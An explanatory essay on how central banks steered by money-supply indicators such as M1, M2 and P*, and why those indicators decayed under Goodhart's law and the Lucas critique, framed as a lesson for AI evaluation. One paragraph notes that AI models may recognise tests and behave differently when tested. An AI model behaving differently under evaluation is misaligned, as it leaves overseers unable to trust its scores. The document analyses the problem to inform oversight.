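# How central banks abandoned broken indicators and what AI overseers can learn

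## Why overseers steer by indicators, and how an indicator fails

A central bank sets a country's short-term interest rates, usually with stable prices as its main goal. In the mid-1970s, many central banks began to steer by the growth of the money supply because they expected changes in it to come before changes in spending and prices. Most had stopped within about fifteen years because the link between money and spending had become too loose to be useful. People who judge the safety of AI systems now rely on test scores in a similar way, and some of those scores are losing their meaning too.

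Both kinds of overseer find out late, or never, whether they have achieved their final goal. A central bank that changes interest rates today waits many months to learn what happened to prices. An AI developer wants a system to cause few serious harms over its whole time in use, but has to decide whether to release it before any of that use has taken place. So both act on an indicator, a quantity that they can measure now and that they believe goes along with the goal. Indicator decay is the weakening of the link between the indicator and the goal.

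### What a bank does with an indicator

*The Inefficiency of Short-Run Monetary Targets for Monetary Policy* (Benjamin Friedman, 1977) describes how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used the money supply to steer policy. Once a quarter, its policy committee translated its goals for economic growth, jobs and prices into target growth rates for money over the next year. Between those decisions, it moved the federal funds rate, the overnight rate at which banks lend to each other, to bring money growth to the targets. The funds rate is the instrument, which the central bank controls closely. Money is an intermediate target, an indicator that the central bank tries to hold at an announced value because it believes the indicator leads the final goal. New money figures came out every Thursday, and financial markets compared them with the targets.

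If the bank knew at every moment what spending was doing, it could set the interest rate from that and ignore money, the middle link. Friedman's reason for watching money is that information about it arrives sooner. Money figures come out weekly, while income figures cover a whole quarter and take longer to publish, so the bank can track money within the quarter but not income. Even if both figures came out on the same day, money could still move first, since people build up their balances before they spend.

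Suppose a bank picks an interest rate at which it expects both money and spending to come in on plan, and after a month money is 2% above its path. Perhaps people are spending more than the bank foresaw and need more money to do it. Or perhaps they just want to hold more money, with no plan to spend it. In Friedman's model the surprise in money is the sum of the two:

money surprise = money-demand shock + *b* × spending shock

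where money demand is how much money people and firms wish to hold, given their incomes and interest rates, and *b* is the extra money they hold per unit of extra spending. A bank with an intermediate target moves interest rates until money is back on its path, whichever shock caused the surprise. A bank can also treat money as an information variable: it reads the 2% as evidence and makes no commitment to bring money back to any value. If the two shocks are unrelated, its best estimate is

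spending shock ≈ *bS* / (*D* + *b*²*S*) × money surprise

where *S* and *D* are the variances of the spending shock and the money-demand shock, that is, how much each tends to jump about. Take *b* = 1. If money demand never shifts (*D* = 0), the bank should put the whole 2% down to spending. If the two shocks are equally variable, it should put down 1%, and if money demand is three times as variable as spending, half a percent. Friedman's conclusion was that holding money to a target matches the best use of the same figures only if money demand is perfectly stable and also does not respond to interest rates. In any other case the bank does better to weigh the money figures than to obey them.

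The cruder rule still had advantages. In the 1978 lecture *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy*, the Governor of the Bank of England granted that hitting a money target was not an end in itself. But he argued that an announced target gave people a fixed point in a time of general uncertainty, made unpopular measures easier to explain, and could prompt the authorities to act sooner. An information variable does none of this, and leaves more room for excuses. Friedman set aside the worry about excuses by assuming that central bankers are competent and public-spirited, and remarked that an analyst who takes the policymaker for a fool or a scoundrel will always prefer the tightest straitjacket. The disagreement is partly about how far to trust the overseer, so data on money could not have settled it.

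### Money, velocity and spending

The case for steering by money starts from an identity, which the Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Aggregates*, a report for the US Congress, sets out:

*MV* = *PY*

*M* is the stock of money, *P* the price level and *Y* the quantity of goods and services, so *PY* is total spending in money terms. *V* is velocity, the number of times the average unit of money changes hands in a year. Statisticians do not observe velocity directly but calculate it by dividing total spending by the stock of money, so the equation is always true. A money target, however, relies on a forecast of *V*, and it fails if that forecast is wrong.

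If velocity is steady, 5% more money means 5% more spending, and if output grows by 3%, prices rise by about 2%. If velocity falls by 4% and money still grows by 5%, spending grows by only about 1% (1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008), so either prices fall or output grows by less than 3%. If velocity instead rises by 4%, spending grows by about 9%, which with the same output growth means inflation of about 6%. The bank hits its money target exactly in all three cases, so the money figures don't show the difference.

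Over long periods, money growth has been a good guide to spending and prices. Between 1960 and 2008, by the Congressional Research Service's figures, the US aggregate M2 (cash, checking deposits and various savings deposits) grew by 7.0% a year and real output by 3.3%. The difference, 3.7 percentage points, equals the average annual rise in prices. But an average over half a century is not much use to a committee that meets every month. In the 1970s, spending grew by 11.2% a year and M2 by 9.9%, a gap of more than a percentage point a year over the decade.

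A target can work as long as velocity is predictable, even if it isn't constant. The velocity of M1, a narrower aggregate of roughly cash and checking deposits, rose by about 3.3% a year from 1959 to 1981. A bank that trusted the trend and wanted 5% more spending would have aimed for about 1.7% more M1. Economists could also explain fairly well why velocity moved. In a model by William Baumol and James Tobin, people hold money only to make payments, and weigh the interest they forgo against the cost and nuisance of turning other assets into cash. When interest rates rise, or when conversion gets easier or cheaper, people hold less money for the same spending and velocity goes up. So a bank could hope to predict velocity from interest rates, as long as the cost of moving between assets and the range of available assets did not change much.

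### Why money, and why in the 1970s

Before the Federal Reserve steered by money, it steered by other indicators. In the 1950s it used banks' free reserves, the reserves they held beyond the legal minimum less what they had borrowed from the Federal Reserve. As Friedman recounts, critics showed that the level of free reserves meant little by itself, because its effect depended on the gap between the reserves banks had and the reserves they wanted, and the Federal Reserve could not observe what they wanted. It turned to short-term interest rates, which inflation made unreliable for a similar reason. An 8% interest rate is expensive for borrowers who expect 3% inflation but cheap for those who expect 10%. Nobody can observe these expectations, so nobody can observe the real interest rate, and the Bank of England's Governor gave this as the reason the argument shifted in favour of quantities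 of money over interest rates.

The international monetary system had also changed. Until the early 1970s the major currencies had fixed exchange rates, and a central bank that must defend an exchange rate cannot freely choose how fast money grows. Once rates floated, central banks could choose. They had also lost what the Governor regarded as one of the old guarantees of stability, and a money target offered a new one. Bernanke and Mishkin's *Central Bank Behavior and the Strategy of Monetary Policy* compares six industrial countries and finds that central banks often adopted money targets when inflation threatened to get out of control. West Germany announced a target in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975.

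In 1970 the economist William Poole showed that steering by money works better than steering by interest rates when spending is erratic and money demand is stable, but that the ranking can reverse when money demand is erratic. Supporters of money targets believed that money demand was stable, and statistical work from the late 1960s appeared to support them. However, economists had estimated the money-demand relationship using data from years when central banks were not yet trying to use it.

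### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The remark came in a paper on Britain's troubles with the system of monetary control it had adopted in 1971, later reprinted in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. In a first-person account that a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous throwaway line that rested on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. He had noticed that by 1975 the link between money and spending had broken down in many countries, and that it had broken down worst for the monetary aggregate each central bank had picked.

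That evidence is only suggestive. Announced targets were only months old by 1975, so if pressure caused the breakdown, it must have come mostly from the unannounced aims that both the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had pursued for some years. The way the banks chose their indicators may also explain the breakdown. Each bank chose the aggregate with the best record, and a best record is partly luck. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a "regressional" effect, in which anyone who selects on a noisy measure also selects some of the noise. The same is true of choosing among measures, so a bank that takes the best-fitting of several aggregates should expect a worse fit afterwards, even if nobody responds to the target.

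Most people know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) traces her version to an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's wording covers more cases than Goodhart's. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that a thermostat targets the room temperature it measures, yet temperature remains an excellent measure of what the thermostat is for. Likewise, the number of smallpox infections is a very good measure of progress against smallpox. Goodhart was talking about a regularity linking something measured to something else the authorities wanted. Where the measured thing is the goal itself, there is no link to collapse, though people can still falsify the figures.

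*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an everyday example. Sales of wedding rings in April correlate with weddings in June and, more loosely, with births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation depended on nobody having a reason to avoid buying a ring.

### The Lucas critique

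In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, supplied the argument that Goodhart's remark had gone without. Economists at the time described the economy by an equation of the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *e*ₜ)

in which *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, *e* is chance and *θ* is a set of numbers that they estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they put each in turn in the place of *x* and left *θ* alone. But *θ* is a summary of how people decide to save, invest and set prices. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and what they expect depends on the policy they are living under. If *λ* stands for the rule that policy follows, *θ* is really *θ*(*λ*), and a new rule brings new numbers with it.

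The error can be large. The standard method of estimating how much an investment tax credit would raise firms' desired stock of equipment in effect treated any credit as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, with firms aware of the pattern. Firms then have a strong reason to move purchases into the year when the credit is on. Assuming plausible interest and depreciation rates, and that firms adjust fully within a year, he calculated that switching the credit on would have about 4.5 times the effect given by the standard method.

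Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment is low. In his version, firms produce more when prices are higher than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of its own product. As long as average inflation stays the same, the data show what looks like a dependable trade-off between inflation and output. If a government then accepts permanently higher inflation to get more output, it gets only the inflation, because firms come to expect it.

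A model can still forecast well despite this. Forecasters in the 1970s kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them for recent errors, and Lucas granted that their short-term forecasts were good. But he argued that a good forecasting record under one policy is no evidence about what would happen under another. Friedman acknowledged that the critique also applied to Poole's comparison, because it assumed that people would hold money and spend in the same way whichever target the bank chose.

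Goodhart considers his law and the Lucas critique closely related, but thinks his own is slightly broader because the authorities can adapt too. They like to report that they met the targets they set, and may do nothing when they notice a bank manipulating the figures. Steele finds Goodhart's version gloomier. Lucas left policymakers a solution, which is to announce a rule, stick to it, and work out how people who understand it will respond.

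### Three causes of decay

Some indicators fail because conditions change, not because of Goodhart's law. *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve* (Bernanke, 2006) reports that people outside the United States held between half and two-thirds of US currency in the mid-2000s, so the amount of currency could jump for reasons that had little to do with American spending. These people were not holding dollars to get around a money target. In a footnote, Lucas also attributed some of the drift in economic relationships to technological change.

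An indicator can also fail because the way it is measured changes. In 1971 the Federal Reserve published five definitions of money, M1 to M5. It redrew them in 1980, and the M2 of 2006 corresponds roughly to what it had earlier called M3. An analyst who combines the published figures without noticing the change will find a break in the relationship caused by the new definitions, not by anything households or banks did.

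An indicator can also fail because the people being steered adapt to the control. For example, a central bank tries to control one class of deposits, and commercial banks invent an account that serves the same purpose but falls outside the definition. Strictly speaking, Goodhart's law refers only to this kind of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant apply the name to any case in which optimizing a proxy breaks its link with the goal, but that includes cases of bad luck in which nobody has responded to anything.

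In practice the causes are hard to tell apart. Some of the new US bank accounts came from better technology. Others came from banks' efforts to escape regulations, which is adaptation, but to a different control from the money target. Bernanke doubted that Goodhart's law explained much of the American experience, because the Federal Reserve had never systematically exploited the link between money and spending, except perhaps from 1979 to 1982. The right response depends on the cause. If the surroundings have changed, the overseer can re-estimate the relationship and carry on until they change again. If people have adapted to the control, the new estimate will probably fail too as soon as the overseer starts to use it.

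An AI evaluation is a set of tasks or questions that testers give to a model. They use its score to judge something they cannot observe directly, such as what the model could help an attacker do or how it will behave once people rely on it. Developers who want a good score can choose training data and methods with the test in mind. Training on similar tasks strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not it improves the quality the testers care about. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

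## United States: the narrow money target M1, 1975 to 1987

The Federal Reserve began reporting growth targets for M1 to Congress in 1975. To choose a target, it had to know how much M1 people and firms would want to hold at the level of spending it was aiming for. Economists had an equation for this that fitted the data well up to 1973. Its predictions started to go wrong in 1974, and a year after the Fed set its first targets, they were off by almost 10%.

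### The money-demand equation

The equation starts from the Baumol-Tobin model. In its simplest form, the model gives the amount of money people want to hold as

*M* = √(*bT* / 2*r*)

where *T* is the value of their payments, *r* is the interest rate they give up by holding money, and *b* is the cost of turning other assets into cash. If payments double, people hold about 41% more money. If *b* halves, they hold about 29% less. But *b* covers everything from brokers' fees to the time it takes to go to the bank, and nobody publishes a figure for it. Economists therefore assumed that it stayed constant after inflation, and used national income to stand for payments.

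Goldfeld (1976), in *The Case of the Missing Money*, used a version in logarithms, where each coefficient shows the percentage change in desired money when income or the interest rate changes by 1%:

ln *m*\* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ ln *y* + *a*₃ ln *r*

Here *m*\* is the M1 that people want to hold, adjusted for inflation, and *y* is real gross national product (GNP). Desired money rises with income and falls with interest rates, so *a*₂ is positive and *a*₃ negative. (He actually used two interest rates, one on savings deposits and one on commercial paper, which is short-term company debt.)

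People don't adjust their balances all at once. The equation assumes that each quarter they close a fraction *γ* of the gap between what they hold and what they want:

ln *m*ₜ − ln *m*ₜ₋₁ = *γ* (ln *m*\*ₜ − ln *m*ₜ₋₁)

Putting the two together gives

ln *m*ₜ = *γa*₁ + *γa*₂ ln *y*ₜ + *γa*₃ ln *r*ₜ + (1 − *γ*) ln *m*ₜ₋₁

so this quarter's balances depend on income, interest rates and last quarter's balances. The adjustment is slow. William Brainard, who commented on the paper when it came out, put *γ* at something like 15%. At that speed, if people decide that they want 10% less money, their balances fall by 1.5% in the first quarter and by about 8% after ten quarters.

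### Goldfeld's forecasts

Goldfeld estimated the equation on data from 1952 to the end of 1973 and used it to forecast the next ten quarters. He used actual figures for income and interest rates, so errors in forecasting them could not cause a miss. The equation also required the previous quarter's money balances. His static forecast used the actual balances, while his dynamic forecast used the equation's own prediction for the previous quarter and therefore no actual money data after 1973.

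Both forecasts were too high in every quarter. The table shows by how much, in billions of 1972 dollars.

| Quarter | Actual M1 | Dynamic forecast | Dynamic error | Dynamic error, % of actual | Static error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 Q1 | 244.4 | 245.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1974 Q2 | 241.2 | 244.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1974 Q3 | 236.7 | 242.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 1974 Q4 | 232.3 | 241.8 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
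| 1975 Q1 | 226.9 | 241.6 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 1975 Q2 | 228.6 | 242.6 | 14.0 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| 1975 Q3 | 228.7 | 243.8 | 15.1 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| 1975 Q4 | 226.1 | 245.4 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 1976 Q1 | 225.9 | 248.2 | 22.3 | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| 1976 Q2 | 227.9 | 250.3 | 22.3 | 9.8 | 3.7 |

By the second quarter of 1976, people held 9.8% less money than the dynamic forecast had predicted, a gap of nearly $30 billion at the prices of the time. Some error is normal that far ahead, but when Goldfeld fitted the same equation to data ending in mid-1971 and ran it forward ten quarters, it missed by only 2.6%. The recession of 1973 to 1975 doesn't explain the difference, because although the equation had tended to predict too much money in earlier downturns, it had never missed by nearly this much.

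The static errors are much smaller, and the last of them is only 1.6% of M1. Suppose that people permanently reduce their money holdings by 10% and the equation doesn't allow for it. Each quarter the equation predicts a move towards the old, higher level, but a static forecast starts from what people actually held the quarter before. It therefore misses by only *γ* times 10%, or about 1.5%, however long the shift has lasted. Goldfeld observed that static forecasting tends to put the equation back on track each quarter. A dynamic forecast carries most of the old error forward. In the first quarter of 1976, for example, the static error of 5.7 plus about 85% of the previous dynamic error of 19.4 comes to 22.2, almost exactly the figure in the table. Someone who had only the static forecasts could still have noticed that all ten were too high.

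The Federal Reserve's staff had run into the problem a little earlier. In *Some Problems of Money Demand*, Enzler, Johnson and Paulus (1976) used an equation to forecast demand deposits, the checking accounts that make up most of M1. They did not regard the errors as unusual until late 1974. In early 1974, when a deep recession looked likely, the staff had also tried a version of the equation that replaced current income with the highest income yet reached, on the theory that people who learn to manage with less cash in good times keep doing so in bad times. The change was sensible, but it made the errors look normal until the summer of 1975. By early 1976, the original equation was off by 14.6% of demand deposits and the altered one by 11.6%.

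### Where the money went

Goldfeld's equation still predicted currency well, but its error for demand deposits reached 14.3%. When he forecast each group of holders separately, nonfinancial firms accounted for roughly half of the shortfall, though they held only about 30% of M1.

New kinds of account had taken some of these deposits. Banks could not legally pay interest on demand deposits, but from the early 1970s some New England banks offered negotiable order of withdrawal (NOW) accounts, which paid interest and worked much like checking accounts. In November 1975 regulators let businesses open savings accounts at commercial banks, and within a year these held over $6.5 billion. Goldfeld guessed that the new accounts had taken about $4 billion out of demand deposits. Firms had also repaid bank loans, so they no longer needed the deposits that banks required borrowers to keep. The new accounts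 and the loan repayments together explained about 20% of the error.

Much of the rest probably came from changes in how companies managed cash. *Financial Innovation and the Monetary Aggregates* (Porter, Simpson and Mauskopf, 1979) describes some of the techniques, which large firms took up from about 1973. In one, a firm writes its cheques on an out-of-the-way bank that receives a single batch of cheques early each day, so by noon the firm knows exactly how much it must pay out and can invest the rest overnight. In another, a firm collects receipts from scattered accounts into one. In the standard model of a firm's cash, by Merton Miller and Daniel Orr, average balances vary with the cube root of the variance of daily cash flows, so a firm that halves this variance can hold about 21% less. High interest rates in 1973 and 1974 made these systems worth paying for, and computers made them cheaper.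 In the square-root formula, these changes amount to a fall in *b*, which the equation had no variable to capture.

Goldfeld tried to repair the equation. He added the highest interest rate yet reached, because firms keep a cash-management technique once they have paid to learn it. He also added a measure of the value of cheques written. The best version cut the error for mid-1976 to 2.2%. But when he used it to forecast one year ahead from eight dates before the trouble started, it did worse than the original equation from six of them. He called such repairs "a mirage of an explanation". If he had judged them only on the period he was trying to explain, he would have thought the puzzle was nearly solved.

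Goldfeld also tested whether money growth still predicted spending directly. If it did, economists who favoured money targets could argue that money demand didn't matter. An equation predicting spending from money growth, fitted through 1972, underpredicted the rise in GNP over the year to mid-1976 by $107 billion. Velocity had risen, so a central bank that hit its M1 target would have got more spending than it planned. Goldfeld thought the Federal Reserve should lean towards interest rates for the time being, and suspected that it was still giving M1 too much weight.

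From early 1977 to the autumn of 1978, money demand seemed to have dropped once and then resumed its old pattern from the lower level. Porter and colleagues, using a similar equation, found that the forecast error stayed at about 11% during this period. An overseer could reasonably have subtracted 11% from the forecasts and kept using them. Over the next two quarters, the error jumped to 15.5%. The broader aggregate M2 was also well below its forecast, so people had not simply moved the money into savings accounts at the same banks.

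### Targets that started afresh each time

In March 1975 Congress passed a resolution asking the Federal Reserve to announce how fast it intended money to grow. The Federal Reserve responded with growth ranges for M1 and several broader aggregates. At first it set new one-year ranges every quarter, and from 1979 it usually set them once a year. It measured each range from the actual amount of money at the start, even if that amount was far from the previous target, a practice economists call base drift.

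Broaddus and Goodfriend give an example in *Base Drift and the Longer Run Growth of M1*. The Federal Reserve sets a target range of 4 to 8% for M1 growth, and the 6% midpoint would bring M1 to $500 billion by the end of the year. M1 reaches $520 billion instead. The next year's range starts from $520 billion, so 6% growth takes M1 to about $551 billion, rather than the $530 billion it would have reached after two years at the midpoint. The first year's miss stays in the money supply permanently, even though the second year's report can show that the Federal Reserve hit its target exactly.

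Most of the misses were upward. After adjusting for changes in accounts, Broaddus and Goodfriend found that M1 ended above its range in 1977, 1978, 1980 and 1982, and below it only in 1981. In 1979 it ended in the upper third of the range. By the end of 1984, M1 was $57.3 billion higher than it would have been if the Federal Reserve had hit the midpoint of every range. That excess was about a quarter of M1's total increase since 1975. The targets were meant to slow M1's growth, but its trend rate over those nine years was 6.7% a year, compared with 5.6% in the ten years before.

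Broaddus and Goodfriend wanted each range to start from the midpoint of the one before, so that the Federal Reserve would have to undo its misses. Otherwise, they argued, it had little reason to correct an overshoot late in the year, and the public had little reason to believe the targets. But this rule would cause trouble if money demand had really shifted. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1986) argued that a ban on all adjustments to the starting point would probably lead to the wrong policy, because the starting point would often need to move even if M1 always grew at the midpoint of its range. Broaddus and Goodfriend accepted such adjustments only when the evidence of a permanent shift in money demand was conclusive.

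Changes in money demand can justify some of the drift. In 1982 and 1983 people wanted more money for the same spending, and inflation stayed low even though M1 overshot. The overshoots of 1977 and 1978 are harder to defend. The forecast errors were flat for most of those two years, and before and after that they showed people wanting less money than expected. To adjust the base for changes in demand, the Federal Reserve would have had to lower it.

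### Steering by reserves, 1979 to 1982

Until October 1979 the Federal Reserve moved the federal funds rate only in small steps, and when the rate it wanted conflicted with the money target, it usually gave priority to the rate. By the summer of 1979 inflation was in double digits, but the Federal Reserve had raised the funds rate only from about 10% to 10⅝% since the start of the year.

Paul Volcker, who became chairman that August, was an unlikely person to base policy on M1. *The Reform of October 1979* (Lindsey, Orphanides and Rasche, 2005) quotes him as saying at a meeting that April that "the only reasonable conclusion is not to put much weight on the aggregates". He changed course because small rate rises had not convinced people that the Federal Reserve was serious about inflation. *Managing a New Policy Framework* (Kliesen and Wheelock, 2020) says he wanted something that would impress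 the markets. A money target also let interest rates go very high without the committee voting for a particular number, which made the policy easier to defend in public.

The new procedure worked through the reserves that banks had to keep in proportion to their deposits. Federal Reserve staff calculated how much banks would need if M1 grew on target, and the Federal Reserve then supplied reserves along that path by buying and selling securities. Reserves supplied this way are called nonborrowed reserves. If deposits grew too fast, banks ran short and had to borrow from the Federal Reserve. They were reluctant to do this unless the funds rate was well above what the Federal Reserve charged, so the funds rate rose as borrowing increased. Higher rates then discouraged people from holding money, and M1 growth slowed. The committee also widened the range it allowed for the funds rate, from between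 half and three-quarters of a percentage point to four points.

Interest rates swung much further than before. The funds rate rose from about 12% to nearly 20% in April 1980, fell below 8% that August, and then climbed again. Inflation fell from 10.2% in 1980 to 4.3% in 1982, but Broaddus and Goodfriend don't count this as a success for the M1 target. The announced targets called for a gradual slowdown in M1 growth. Instead, M1 overshot its range in 1980 and undershot it in 1981, when it grew 4.6 percentage points more slowly than the average of the previous five years. Broaddus and Goodfriend think this unannounced shock brought inflation down and may also have made the recession of 1981 and 1982 worse.

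### Two definitions of M1

While the committee was trying harder to control M1, new kinds of accounts were making M1 difficult to define. In late 1978 regulators allowed banks to offer automatic transfer accounts, which pay interest and move money into checking as the customer needs it. The official M1 did not include these accounts, so it fell when people moved money into them from ordinary checking accounts. The Federal Reserve expected this to take 3 percentage points off M1 growth in 1979, so it announced a range of 1½ to 4½% instead of the 4½ to 7½% it would otherwise have set. By the middle of the year it had halved its estimate of the effect and raised the range. The final estimate was 1¼ points.

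In 1980 the Federal Reserve replaced M1 with two measures. M1-A was close to the old definition, and M1-B added the new interest-bearing checking accounts. Congress legalised NOW accounts nationwide from the end of that year, and people moved money into them from savings accounts as well as from checking. The money from savings inflated M1-B, by 2.7 percentage points in 1981 according to Broaddus and Goodfriend, which was about the width of the target range. The Federal Reserve published adjusted figures that left out its estimate of this money. At the start of 1982 it dropped M1-A and renamed M1-B as M1.

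Even with the new accounts included, M1 differed from the M1 of the 1960s because people now kept some of their savings in it, where they earned interest. Nobody had much experience of how these deposits would respond to income or interest rates. *When Did the FOMC Begin Targeting the Federal Funds Rate?* (Thornton, 2004) reports that in March 1982 Lyle Gramley, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, told the committee that something "very, very unusual" was happening to the demand for them. M1 was growing quickly in a deep recession, so if the committee kept to its procedure, it would have to push interest rates up.

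### Volcker suspends M1

On 5 October 1982 the committee decided to give M1 much less weight than usual and set no range for it for the rest of the year. Lawrence Roos, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and a firm believer in money targets, complained that the plan was to "bury my old friend M1" and asked for a study first. Volcker replied that no amount of study would let them predict what M1 would do in the short run. Three members voted against the decision.

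Four days later Volcker explained it to reporters in Hot Springs, Virginia, giving two technical reasons (*Transcript of Press Conference of Paul A. Volcker*, 1982). Many tax-exempt savings certificates were expiring, and their owners would leave the money in checking accounts for a few weeks while they decided what to do with it. Soon after, banks would begin to offer a new account that paid market interest rates and allowed a few cheques a month. Whether it belonged in M1 or M2 would depend on rules that were not yet final. He guessed that the account would make M1 smaller, but said that nobody could measure the effect, even afterwards. He said that if the Federal Reserve insisted on controlling M1 during these changes, it would "distort the economy to achieve a statistic".

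Volcker presented the change as temporary and said it had "Zero policy significance". He compared it to a detour around roadworks, and to a family moving into an apartment while builders repair their house after a tree blew into it. He did not say when M1 would return, only that it would depend on when the Federal Reserve felt confident that the disturbance had settled.

The reporters suspected that he was easing policy. The Federal Reserve had cut its lending rate the day before, unemployment was high, and congressional elections were less than a month away. They asked whether weak banks or the slow recovery had influenced the decision and whether he was now trying to push short-term interest rates down. He denied it and pointed out that the Federal Reserve had raised its lending rate at about the same point before the 1980 election.

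The reporters were at least partly right. The records that Thornton examined show that the committee had begun to move away from the reserve procedure that summer. In late September Volcker had told its members that he did not intend to apply the procedure mechanically, because doing so would tighten policy. At the October meeting, one member suggested that Volcker wanted to hold interest rates steady or lower them, and Volcker answered, "I'd like to see them a little easier". Still, the technical problems were real, and he could not have known how they would turn out. He had two good reasons to stop following M1 but gave the public only one. The Federal Reserve was also vague about what replaced the procedure. Thornton finds that it had in effect gone back to steering the funds rate, though it never formally announced this.

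The distortions Volcker had warned about mattered little. Some money left M1 for the new account, and some came in from savings when regulators allowed another type of checking account in early 1983. Broaddus and Goodfriend report that the Federal Reserve later estimated the two flows to be roughly equal. M1 nevertheless grew by 12.3% over the following year, because its velocity had dropped. Roos predicted that double-digit inflation would return within a few years unless the Federal Reserve slowed M1 growth, but inflation stayed below 4%.

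Volcker had mentioned this possibility too, near the end of the press conference, when he said that the long rise in velocity might stop or reverse if inflation and interest rates stayed low. That would be a lasting change, so his remark didn't fit well with the idea of a detour.

### The end of the M1 target, and Goodhart's law

The Federal Reserve set a "monitoring" range for M1 in 1983 and began to give M1 more weight again in July 1984. But it moved the range's starting point in mid-1983 and again in mid-1985, each time after M1 had grown too fast. Its economists could not find a stable relationship between M1 and spending, and in 1987 it stopped setting a target for M1 but kept its range for M2.

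Bernanke mainly blames deregulation and financial innovation for the unstable relationships and gives Goodhart's law little weight here. The timing of the first breakdown supports his view, because the forecast errors began in 1974, before the first target went to Congress. The committee had paid some attention to money growth since 1970, but it rarely let a money target override the interest rate it wanted. Company treasurers were responding to high interest rates and the ban on interest on checking deposits, and they had no reason to care whether M1 was on target. When Goldfeld presented his paper, the economist Martin Feldstein suggested that the Federal Reserve's adoption of money targets might itself have changed the equation. That is possible, but the cash-management techniques are a simpler explanation, and firms would have wanted those even without a target.

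The second breakdown came during and just after 1979 to 1982, the one period for which Bernanke allows a possible exception. Broaddus and Goodfriend think the policy may have caused much of the fall in velocity. Interest rates fell along with inflation, so people gave up less interest by holding money. The speed of this change depended on how quickly people came to believe that inflation would stay low, and there was no good way to forecast that. This is closer to the Lucas critique than to banks dodging a control, since nobody was trying to get around the M1 target. On this account, the Federal Reserve still helped to break the relationship by using it. The new checking accounts arrived in the same years and also changed how people used M1, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the policy.

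## United States: the replacement target M2, 1987 to 2000

When the Federal Reserve stopped setting a target for M1 in 1987, M2 became its main money target. M2 looked safer because many of the shifts that had upset M1 didn't change the M2 total. If a household moves $100 from a checking account to a savings account, M1 falls by $100, but M2 stays the same because it includes both accounts. Ragan and Trehan explain in *Is It Time to Look at M2 Again?* (1998) that M2 contained most of the close substitutes for M1. M2's velocity was also reassuring, because between 1955 and 1988 it moved up and down with interest rates but kept returning to about 1.7.

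This protection works only for shifts inside M2. If the household puts $100 of its savings into a bond fund, M2 falls by $100, even if the household's spending plans have not changed. M2 had also fallen well short of forecasts once before, in the late 1970s.

### P\*: from M2 to an inflation forecast

In 1989 economists at the Federal Reserve Board turned M2's steady velocity into a forecast of inflation. Their model, P\* (pronounced "P-star"), takes the identity *MV* = *PY* and replaces velocity and output with their long-run values:

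P\* = M2 × V\* / Q\*

V\* is the average velocity of M2 from 1955 to 1988. Q\* is potential output, an estimate of what the economy can produce without overheating. P\* is then the price level that the current stock of M2 will eventually support. If actual prices are below P\*, inflation should rise until they catch up, and if they are above it, inflation should fall. In its simplest form, the forecast is

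change in inflation over the next year = *a* × (ln P\* − ln P)

where P is the actual price level and *a* is about 0.16 on data from 1960 to 1988. Suppose M2 is $3,000 billion, V\* is 1.7 and Q\* is $4,250 billion at base-year prices. P\* is then 1.20. If the price index stands at 1.15, prices are about 4% too low for the amount of money in existence, and the model predicts that inflation will rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

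In *Is the Price Level Tied to the M2 Monetary Aggregate*, Hallman, Porter and Small (1991) reported that P\* forecast inflation well compared with models based on the Phillips curve and with more typical monetarist models. The *New York Times* put the model on its front page. In *P\*: Not the Inflation Forecaster's Holy Grail*, Christiano (1989) compared how P\* and eight other methods would have forecast inflation in the 1970s and 1980s, and found P\* neither exceptionally good nor exceptionally bad.

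The Federal Reserve had a target range for M2 but not for P\*, which was only an information variable. In a 1989 commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, John Carlson reported doubts about V\*. Some analysts thought deregulation had permanently drawn money into bank deposits, and velocity since 1982 had been a little below its long-run average. They were right to worry that V\* might change, but velocity rose over the next few years.

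### Velocity moves to a new level

In the early 1990s M2 grew much more slowly than the models predicted, while spending kept growing. Velocity rose from about 1.7 to about 2.0. In a model with V\* fixed at 1.7, the shortage of M2 implied that inflation would fall. Prices kept rising in 1991 and 1992, although according to Bernanke P\* would have predicted deflation for those years if nobody had adjusted it by judgement.

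Under the formula, a forecaster who uses 1.7 for V\* when it is really 2.0 will forecast inflation too low by 0.16 × (ln 2.0 − ln 1.7), or about 2.6 percentage points a year. Orphanides and Porter (1998), in *P\* Revisited*, found that inflation was on average 1.65 points above the fixed-velocity forecast from 1991 to 1997, compared with an average error of 0.15 points from 1961 to 1989.

Richard Porter, who had helped design P\*, worked with Orphanides to repair it. They re-estimated V\* every quarter from the relationship between velocity and the interest people give up by holding M2 instead of Treasury bills. In the early 1990s velocity rose much further than this interest gap could explain, which suggested that V\* had moved. The average size of the error in predicting inflation was less than half a point for their two best versions, compared with 1.74 points for the version with a constant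 V\*.

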